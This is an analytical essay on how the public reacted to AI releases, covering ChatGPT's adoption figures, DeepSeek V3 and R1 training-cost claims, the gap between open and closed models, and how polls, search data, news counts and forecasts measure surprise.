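OpenAI had planned to launch its chatbot with GPT-4. Altman and a few colleagues worried that newcomers who met GPT-4 and the chat page together would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for a person in conversation. He therefore pushed to release the chat page with the weaker model first, which in effect split one apparent jump into two. He expected GPT-4 to follow in January. Murati says the purpose was to get feedback from researchers that would help make GPT-4 safer, and the launch post also asked for feedback. The two motives are compatible, but Altman gave his account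 more than two years later, when the decision already looked wise.

### How many people used it

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, but that figure doesn't show how many of them came back. The more famous figure, 100 million monthly users by January 2023, is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), they used data from the web analytics firm Similarweb, which showed an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gives the monthly figure as 123 million unique visitors. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* says the UBS estimate was based only partly on its data.

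Unique visitors aren't quite the same as users, because someone with a phone and a laptop may count twice, and someone turned away by the overloaded servers may count too. If both Similarweb averages are right, the average visitor came on only about three days that month, so many people were just trying it out. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, suggested to Altman that some people tried the first version, never updated their opinion, and were then amazed by a much later model because they had missed everything in between.

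*THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW*, in Forbes' February–March 2023 issue, put the number of users at just over 5 million, about a twentieth of the UBS figure. Forbes may have made its estimate earlier or counted only people with accounts. The claim that ChatGPT grew faster than any earlier consumer app would hold even if the UBS figure were fairly far off, since UBS estimated that TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million monthly users and Instagram two and a half years. If ChatGPT had only 5 million users at the end of January but kept doubling every month, it would still have reached 100 million about six months after its launch. It might not have kept doubling, so the record is likely but not certain.

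### Easier access or a better model?

On one reading, ChatGPT came as a shock because it suddenly gave people access to a capability that had existed for months. Murati called the API and ChatGPT fundamentally the same technology. Andrew Mayne, who hosted the OpenAI podcast, recalled that GPT-3.5 had been available for months and that ChatGPT's test results looked much the same. Altman said developers were already chatting with the models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out prompts.

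The best evidence for this reading is text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI released in the same week as ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had also trained this model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but offered it through the API. It did not become a sensation as ChatGPT did. Schulman thinks that putting a chat page around an instruction-following model OpenAI had released shortly before ChatGPT, apparently text-davinci-003, would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT.

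However, he also gives the main evidence for the other explanation, that dialogue training made the model useful enough for ordinary people to want it. He described ChatGPT as "maybe slightly above threshold" in how rarely it made things up. The instruction-following model was good at writing and poetry but worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and recognising its own limits, which the usual tests may have missed. He doubts that an outside developer could have matched ChatGPT with a single round of fine-tuning on human-written examples. Altman said OpenAI had considered building a chatbot even before the 2020 API but judged the models too weak.

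The chat format and the model's quality are also hard to separate, because the format improved the training. Schulman said the people who wrote and judged examples found the instruction "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" confusing. For conversation, they already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so they gave better feedback and the model became more consistent.

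Small improvements can also have large effects on adoption. Schulman thinks ChatGPT spread partly because users showed one another what to do with it. Suppose that a chatbot starts with 1,000 users and that each new user brings in R others:

total users after n rounds = 1,000 × (1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ)

Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot and each user brings in R new users on average. If R is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10,000. If R is 1.1, it passes 60,000 after 20 rounds of referrals and keeps growing. A slightly better model or a slightly easier-to-use web page could raise R from 0.9 to 1.1, so explosive adoption is poor evidence of an equally large jump in capability.

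Both readings explain part of what happened. A free chat page would probably have failed in 2020 because the models were too weak. The surprise could perhaps have come in the summer of 2022, but limited access delayed it until November. On this view, the public was months, not years, behind what OpenAI could have offered. The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's own people, and nobody tested a free chat page with the older models.

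### Galactica and LaMDA

Meta's experience in the same month suggests that free access alone wasn't enough to make a language model popular. Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and withdrew it within days after researchers posted convincing but false text it had produced. ChatGPT had the same fault, which OpenAI listed first among its limitations. But Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where people are less tolerant of errors, and unlike OpenAI, it hadn't trained its model on human feedback. The comparison is imperfect because Galactica wasn't online long enough to show whether the public would have liked it.

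Google had published papers on two conversational models, Meena and LaMDA. LaMDA was a capable chatbot, but Google hadn't opened it to the general public. Schulman thought such models were very good at chat, though the examples in the papers were mostly entertainment in which the model played a character. He didn't see them as practical assistants that could, for instance, help him rewrite code. If he was right, Google would have needed to do more than put LaMDA on a public web page to match ChatGPT, but few outsiders could check whether he was.

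### Did ChatGPT speed up the race?

Researchers at rival companies were less impressed by ChatGPT than their managers were. In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that its underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative". Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* reports his claim that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar models. In a tweet quoted in Fortune (2023), he said he wanted to correct the public's perception that ChatGPT was "far ahead of everyone else".

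Although LeCun worked for a competitor, he was largely right about ChatGPT. Anthropic, for example, also had an unreleased model in 2022. But he presumably had no access to GPT-4, the much stronger model that OpenAI had finished training five months earlier. The public was therefore right that OpenAI was ahead, though ChatGPT, which had convinced them, was weak evidence for it.

Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and early in 2023 the company released Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. Google turned a model it had kept from the public into a product within months, which suggests that caution had delayed the release more than technical difficulty. The company's haste showed in Bard's first advertisement, which contained a factual error about a space telescope. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a new version of its Bing search engine in February 2023.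 Altman later confirmed to Stratechery that the new Bing was GPT-4's first public appearance, weeks before the model's official release.

These launches brought existing capability to the public sooner, but there is little sign that the technology advanced faster soon afterward. ChatGPT's popularity interfered with OpenAI's research at first. Forbes reported that the company moved some of ChatGPT's load onto its training supercomputer and that long-term work on its next models became a lower priority. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, two months later than Altman had planned. No rival overtook it for almost a year, and growth on the Epoch index didn't speed up until reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

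The launch may still have affected capability despite that delay. Schulman warned against reading much into a quiet period after a release, because preparing and training a new generation of models takes a long time. Money and chips that companies committed in 2023 might not have produced better public models until 2024 or later. By then OpenAI had its new method for training reasoning models, which would have raised the growth rate whether or not ChatGPT had brought in more investment. We therefore can't separate the two causes using public scores.

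## DeepSeek in January 2025: the belief in a cost breakthrough

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, alarmed investors with a training cost it had published a month earlier. On 26 December 2024 it had released a model called V3 and reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model it had made by training V3 further. On 27 January investors sold technology shares, and shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%.

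### The month between the figure and the alarm

Specialists noticed V3 immediately. In *DeepSeek v3*, the programmer Simon Willison called the training cost by far the most interesting detail. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention in December, as it had caught Anthropic's. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis said in *DeepSeek Debates* that they had been writing about DeepSeek for months while the American public ignored it.

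The release date of DeepSeek V3 contributed to the delayed reaction. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that most of the Western AI world was on holiday. But people were back at work by early January, three weeks before the alarm began.

A better explanation is that V3 gave the public little it didn't already have. It was about as good as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the previous May. R1 was about as good as o1, which OpenAI had first previewed only four months earlier. DeepSeek published scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. R1 also changed what people could infer from the old cost figure. In December they could infer that DeepSeek could make an ordinary chatbot cheaply. In January they could infer that a cheap chatbot and a little extra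 training were enough to match OpenAI's reasoning model, so some of the delay was reasonable.

DeepSeek mentioned in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had used models from an R1 series to teach V3 to reason, so careful readers could have expected R1.

Patel and colleagues also noticed how quickly the popular story had reversed, though both versions were supposed to be bad for Nvidia. In December people worried that AI progress was stalling because bigger models no longer brought big gains, but in late January they worried that efficiency was improving so fast that companies would need fewer chips.

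### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. About 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time, so training it takes far less computing than its size suggests. DeepSeek calculated the training cost by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on each stage by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

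| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Further training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so pretraining took about 54 days.

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the chip hours, but outsiders can check them against the model's published details. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, Epoch AI calculated a total of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The reported chip hours could have supplied more than four times that many, so Epoch AI thought the harder question was why the run had cost so much. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the published details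 and predicts 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's reported number of training tokens, which, as Amodei pointed out, nobody outside the company can verify.

The chips' rental price is less certain than the number of chip-hours used. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that similar chips rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those prices, the same run would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

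### What the figure left out

DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on model designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries, and it included an assumed rent for the chips instead of the cost of buying them.

These omissions are large. Patel and colleagues report that multi-head latent attention, which V3 uses to save memory, took a team several months to develop. They estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H800, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shared those chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, which also used them for trading. V3 therefore cost far less than $1.6 billion, though far more than $5.6 million.

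Denain and Wu's figures for other companies suggest a number in between. They found that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over similar periods. If V3's final run took a similar share of the spending on computing to develop it, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the shares cover all the models a company released in a period, not just one.

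DeepSeek reported the figure honestly, but many people wrongly compared the cost of one training run with the billions that American companies spend on chips, staff and research. Amodei offered a fairer comparison when he disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, had cost "a few $10M's" to train.

### The cost of R1

DeepSeek did not publish the cost of turning V3 into R1 until September 2025, but Epoch AI had estimated it in January. It multiplied about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, which gives about two trillion tokens, and put the whole conversion at roughly $1 million. The number of questions per step was a guess, and half as many would have halved the result.

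The computing for R1 cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek disclosed the figure in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's computing because the number would be embarrassingly large, but the disclosed figure, if accurate, is small.

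The CTV News headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* repeated January's confusion with a new figure. The $294,000 covered only the last step, which built R1 from the existing V3 model. The two official runs together cost about $5.9 million, and R1 accounted for 5% of that.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

AI gets cheaper every year even without a breakthrough, because researchers find better methods and chips improve. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four a year. If a model comes out m months after a comparable one and is worse by a factor of q (meaning that the older model's quality would cost q times as much to reach), its expected cost is

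expected cost = older model's cost / (q × 4^(m/12))

Amodei compared V3 with American models that were seven to ten months older. He estimated that V3 was worse by a factor of about two, which he called generous to DeepSeek. He concluded that V3 could have cost eight times less than those models and still have been on trend. He judged it "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

His arithmetic slightly favors his own side, since a factor of eight requires a gap of 12 months. With a gap of seven to ten months, the expected saving is between 4.5 and 6.3 times. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, which is one reading of "a few $10M's", V3's $5.6 million was 5.4 times less, in the middle of that range.

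However, the answer depends heavily on two guesses, the yearly fall in cost and the quality of V3. The table varies both and uses the same $30 million throughout. Amodei's former team at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. Patel and colleagues attribute a more recent estimate, a factor of ten, to Amodei.

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected cost if V3 was worse by a factor of two | Expected cost if V3 was equally good |
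|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times | $9.7–11.1 million | $19.5–22.2 million |
| 4 times | $4.7–6.7 million | $9.4–13.4 million |
| 10 times | $2.2–3.9 million | $4.4–7.8 million |

Observers disagree about how good V3 is. Willison thought it scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmarks. V3 scores 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, though their confidence intervals overlap. Amodei replied that Sonnet remained much better at real programming, which benchmarks measure poorly. But he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wouldn't give Sonnet's exact cost.

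If he was wrong about quality but right about the yearly fall in costs, DeepSeek's 5.4-fold saving would equal nearly 15 months of normal progress, made in seven to ten months. By the AI Impacts definition, that would be a discontinuity of five to eight months, or nine to twelve if Sonnet cost $50 million. That would be impressive, but far less than the comparison with billions implied.

### The case for a bigger advance

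The strongest evidence for a larger leap is the comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was released in July 2024 and took 30.84 million chip hours to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) emphasises that V3, released five months later, performed as well or better with one-eleventh of the hours on less capable chips. If costs fall fourfold a year, five months should have cut them by less than half.

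Llama was expensive to train, though. Epoch AI points out that Meta's earlier Llama 3 70B lacked many of the methods that made V3 efficient. Meta published its chip hours, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs private, so outsiders had only an inefficient American model to compare with V3. Part of the apparent leap therefore came from secrecy, which hid how cheaply American companies could already train models. Amodei gave some indication of Sonnet's cost only after the panic.

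DeepSeek also solved real engineering problems. Each token in V3 goes to several sub-networks, most of them on different chips, and the H800 moves data between chips more slowly than the version sold in America. Epoch AI calculated that just sending data into the sub-networks could have taken 11 days, and that all the transfers could have taken longer than the 55-day training run. DeepSeek had the chips compute while they waited for data and had sub-networks on neighbouring chips work on the same tokens.

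Experts disagree about how new this was. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had made advances that those companies had not, and expected the companies to copy them almost at once. Buck and Anders recall that V3 was much better than most people, including staff at American AI companies, had expected, which is evidence against Amodei's view that it was ordinary. But those people may have underestimated DeepSeek rather than how fast costs were falling.

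Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1, but its figure for o1 is speculative, and it calls many claims about R1's cheapness overstated. DeepSeek may also have saved money by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues believed that it had, and Amodei took no position. If they were right, some of the quality of V3 and R1 came from work that OpenAI had paid for.

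Another objection to Amodei's essay has nothing to do with cost. He described R1 as essentially a copy of o1. A reader commenting on a repost of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked why he had ignored R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without examples written by people. The ARC Prize team thought R1-Zero mattered more than R1. OpenAI may have already known that this method worked, but nobody outside could have been sure until DeepSeek published it.

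### What people had not expected

Patel and colleagues point out that a month before R1, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that was cheaper to use and beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Three benchmarks are too few to prove that it was the better model, but price and test scores clearly weren't what made R1 famous or caused the alarm about it.

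The biggest difference was that DeepSeek was Chinese. Amodei wrote that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost, and he considered this geopolitically significant. DeepSeek had about 150 employees and was little known in the West. Chinese companies also faced American limits on chip exports, which many people expected to hold them back further.

DeepSeek also gave away R1's weights, so anyone could check its quality and run it without paying DeepSeek. By September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Meta had released open-weight models before, but none had come so close to OpenAI's best so soon.

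The public could use R1 for free in DeepSeek's chat app, whose daily traffic soon exceeded that of Claude and Gemini, according to Patel and colleagues. R1 also showed users its full reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reports that some people got more from the reasoning than from the answer. Amodei suspected that showing the reasoning was a main reason for the attention, and noted that it was a choice about the interface, not a property of the model.

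DeepSeek's low price shocked developers. It charged about $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. In *DeepSeek Debrief*, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) recall the fear that DeepSeek would turn AI models into a cheap commodity. But a lower price doesn't necessarily mean lower costs, and Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's willingness to sell with almost none.

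R1's quick arrival was a departure from the past, though partly due to luck. Amodei explained that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, and that several companies with a good base model could therefore catch up cheaply. He expected this to end as the leading companies spent more.

### Later releases and the lag of open models

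DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 was the first open-weight model to match OpenAI's o1-preview on the tests chosen for *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which the consultancy TechInsights (2026) described as giving GPT-5-class performance at a fraction of the cost while running on Chinese chips from Huawei.

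On paper, V4 was at least as alarming as R1. In January 2025 Amodei had written that Huawei's chips would not compete with Nvidia's any time soon. V4 took over eight months to match GPT-5, and in that time the cost of training a GPT-5-class model should have fallen by a factor of two to three without any breakthrough. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues were still using "DeepSeek moment" to mean January 2025, an indirect sign that V4 had not produced another. People had presumably come to expect cheap, capable Chinese models.

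Cloutier and colleagues describe renewed fear that open models will destroy the leading companies' profits, but they link it to newer models from other developers, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. They think these models can do much of the paid work that Claude does, and say nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, given how often it was downloaded, but it fits the idea that the most alarming release wasn't the most useful one.

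Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the leading closed models from January to late May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the scores. This test is lenient, and requiring a higher score outright raises the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

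Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the gap between open and closed models is closing. They divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved with each period, to between five and six months in the latest. This finding and Epoch AI's can both be true, because Cloutier and colleagues measure the time taken to reach a fixed target, while Epoch AI compares open models with a frontier that keeps moving.

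Epoch AI thinks its estimate of how far open-weight models trail may be too low. These models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out models that companies haven't released. Cloutier and colleagues point out that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it took 114 days to release Fable 5 publicly. Open models that trailed the public frontier by four months would then have trailed Anthropic's internal frontier by nearly eight.

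## Measuring public surprise with polls, searches, news counts and forecasts

Search data and news counts measure attention, which is how much people look at an event. Surprise is how far an event departs from what people expected, and it is harder to measure because someone has to record those expectations beforehand. DeepSeek V3, for example, surprised specialists while almost everyone else ignored it, and R1 drew enormous attention a month later.

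### Forecasts before and after an event

If the same people forecast something before an event and again after it, their surprise is the difference:

surprise = forecast after the event − forecast before it

Suppose a panel forecasts the year an AI will first run a small online shop unaided. Two announcements then attract equal attention. One is of a chatbot its maker has promised for months, and the other is an outside evaluator's report that an AI ran a shop for a week.

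| | Promised chatbot | Evaluator's report |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Panel's forecast the day before | 2031 | 2031 |
| Panel's forecast a week later | 2031 | 2028 |
| Surprise | None | Three years |

A news count can't distinguish the two events. Measured surprise also depends on whose forecast is used. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up surprised Ryan Greenblatt far more than Zvi, who had already read the company's own estimate.

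Some forecasts give the probability that an event will happen by a deadline. If it happens, a standard measure of the surprise is −log₂(p) bits, where p is the forecast probability. An event with a 50% chance scores one bit. The superforecasters gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, which scores 3.3 bits, slightly more than getting three heads in a row from a fair coin. By that measure, the Riemann proof was moderately surprising.

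Forecast dates need a correction because they should move later even when nothing happens. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any given year, it has an even chance of happening within about 6.6 years, however long people have already waited. After a year in which it doesn't happen, the forecast date should therefore be a year later. If the date stays the same, forecasters have come to expect faster progress.

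### Search interest

Google Trends, the usual source for search data, reports a term's share of all searches, scaled so that the month with the highest share in the chosen period scores 100. If a term accounts for 10 searches per million in November and 40 in December, November scores 25 and December scores 100. If the term reaches 400 per million a year later, those scores fall to about 3 and 10, although the term's share of searches in those two months hasn't changed.

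Google scales the search scores for each term separately, so researchers can't just add them together. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) puts monthly US scores for 20 AI-related terms on a common scale, then uses the weighted mixture that explains the most variation, 58.8%, as an index of AI's prominence. The index has a correlation of 0.57 with the share of Americans who told pollsters they had heard a lot about AI, but this is based on only three points in time. Three unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a positive correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time.

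Search terms with everyday meanings also distort the data. "Attention" is the name of a component of modern language models, but most people who search for it want something else. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) found clearer trends for narrower terms. Searches for "self-attention" rose about a year after the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Searches for "large language models" grew from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Those searches probably came mostly from students and engineers, so they are evidence of what specialists had noticed but weak evidence of what the public had.

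### News counts

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the outlets it studied published an average of 132 articles a month about AI before ChatGPT's launch and 842 afterwards. The rise varied by outlet. BuzzFeed's coverage roughly tripled, while Forbes, which had already covered AI more than any other site, increased its output more than sixfold. Only about 1% of Fox News's articles in the study came from the six months before the launch, so for some outlets the count mostly reflects when editors began covering AI. The count also depends on the keywords used, since 127 articles mentioned ChatGPT without mentioning AI.

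*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted headlines by month and found a sharp rise from December 2022 to March 2023. But its November total of 173 covers only the last eight days of the month. At that rate, a full November would have had about 650 headlines, so a chart of the monthly totals exaggerates the first part of the rise.

Search and news data both show that interest surged after ChatGPT's release, but they are too coarse to reveal whether searches and news coverage peaked at the same later events. The search index is monthly, so it can't separate the attention paid to Microsoft's relaunch of Bing, OpenAI's release of GPT-4 and Google's opening of Bard, which all happened between early February and late March 2023.

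News interest can also rise without an obvious cause. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) counted articles that mentioned AI in each year from 1986 to 2016. The number was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009, about three years before AlexNet. The paper gives two possible reasons, the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California, but calls the cause unclear.

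### Polls on awareness, use and concern

Few pollsters have repeated the same question about AI for long, as Our World in Data points out, so most polls are snapshots. Three series are long enough to be useful here:

- Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.
- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the share who think AI does more harm than good.
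- YouGov has asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned, with the later figures from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and, for 2024, from MarketingProfs.

| Year | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | YouGov: concerned about human extinction |
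|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | | |
| 2022 | 38% | | |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 46%, then 43% in November |
| 2024 | 51% | | 36% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | |

Average opinion on Pew's question moved once, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and has been flat since, as changes among age groups cancelled out. Among adults under 30, the concerned share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The other two series fell after 2023 and later recovered. YouGov found that fear of extinction had risen again since March 2025.

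None of these questions measures surprise, because a person can be worried about something they expected. YouGov's wording is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still answer "very concerned" because it would be terrible.

One poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about surprise directly. In March 2026, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% more slowly. Graduates and non-graduates gave nearly the same answers, so better-educated people do not seem to have anticipated the pace any better. But the question relies on memory. Many people probably had no particular expectation until an interviewer asked about it, and by then they knew what had happened. Asking people what AI will be able to do in a year, and interviewing them again a year later, would avoid this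 problem.

Polls give conflicting results on public awareness of AI. Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who say they know "a great deal" or "a good amount" went from 47% to 45% in the year to March 2026. Both polls measure how informed people feel, and a person can feel less informed as a subject grows.

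AI use is easier to report accurately, though the wording of these questions changes too. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, but the 2024 question asked whether people had ever used one, while the 2026 question asked whether they ever use them. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) has more comparable figures, with daily personal use growing from 14% in April 2025 to 19% in August and 21% in November.

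People can also hold strong beliefs about AI without giving it much attention. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% of whom thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues, and the share was barely higher, at about 7%, among those who expected extinction.

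### Forecasting platforms and expert surveys

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, volunteers can change their predictions at any time, so researchers can see how much an event shifted those predictions within days. The volunteers choose to take part and tend to follow AI closely, so they are usually less surprised than the public, and surprised earlier. Forecasts also depend heavily on how each question is worded, and a forecast for "general AI" may move because people have reread the definition.

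Surveys of researchers are less frequent but reach more of the field. AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task. The date by which they gave this an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047, after barely changing between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Researchers could already use GPT-3 in 2022, which suggests that they were surprised by more than new access, but the surveys don't show how much of the shift came from better models and how much from public excitement.

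The forecast dates deserve much less trust than the change in them. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every human occupation by 2116, 69 years later than their date for every task, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The change of wording therefore shifted the forecast about five times as much as a year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4.

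In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts recorded their predictions. The experts' median date for an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, though the experts did somewhat better. This is stronger evidence of surprise than any opinion poll, because it doesn't rely on people remembering what they once thought. But results on different AI tests tend to rise together, so these errors are closer to one large mistake than to several independent ones.

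### Attention set against measured capability

If attention followed capability, the biggest reactions should have come with the biggest steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Release | Step in the public record on the ECI | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | None; the record series begins with GPT-4 | AI coverage grew more than sixfold |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 points | Fear of extinction lower that winter than in 2023 |
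| o1, December 2024 | 6.0 points | As above |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | None | Alarm among investors |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.5 points | Widespread disappointment |

The two releases in late 2024 raised the record by more than twelve points, after a rise of about four in the previous eighteen months, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. YouGov's 36% comes from a poll run between the two releases, from 27 November to 3 December 2024. The fall from 43% a year earlier is too large to be sampling error. People had become less worried about AI just as the public frontier was making its largest measured gains. Concern is only a rough proxy for attention, but if o1-mini and o1-preview had amazed the public, such a poll should have shown some sign of it.

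R1 is the reverse case. Epoch AI gives the improved version that DeepSeek released in May 2025 a score of 142.2, about the same as o1's in December 2024 and five points below that of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The index measures only what a model can do, so it does not reflect R1's free weights, low price or Chinese origin.

The reaction to GPT-5 shows the opposite error. The model set a record almost exactly where the trend line predicted, yet many users and commentators called it a letdown. The name suggested another leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but frequent releases had already given people most of that improvement in smaller steps.

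This explanation fits people who had been using o3, which scored 147.3, better than the many who had kept using GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until then. GPT-5 scored more than 20 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, equal to nearly eighteen months of progress at the recent rate. Some of the loudest complaints came from GPT-4o users, who missed its warmer manner after OpenAI removed it at GPT-5's launch. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. A fault in the system that chose between quick and slower, more careful answers also made GPT-5 perform worse on its first day. In addition, GPT-5's score of 150 is for high reasoning effort, which free users rarely got. Much of the disappointment was therefore about the product and how OpenAI had introduced it, and was poor evidence that AI progress had slowed.

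### Opinion after the incidents of 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the September calls for an AI slowdown attracted wide attention. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down. Pew's latest survey on concern about AI took place in June, before both events, so it can't show whether they affected concern.

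General opinions of AI hardly moved. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September sample was 1,277 people, and assuming August's was about as large, a change of less than four points could easily be chance. August is also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the break-in, which had already happened.

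The best available comparison of how Americans' views on the speed of AI changed over time uses two different pollsters. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Differences in wording can easily hide or create a change of several points. YouGov (2026) got 71% from a question in early May and, judging by the results for each party, about two-thirds from a similar one three weeks later.

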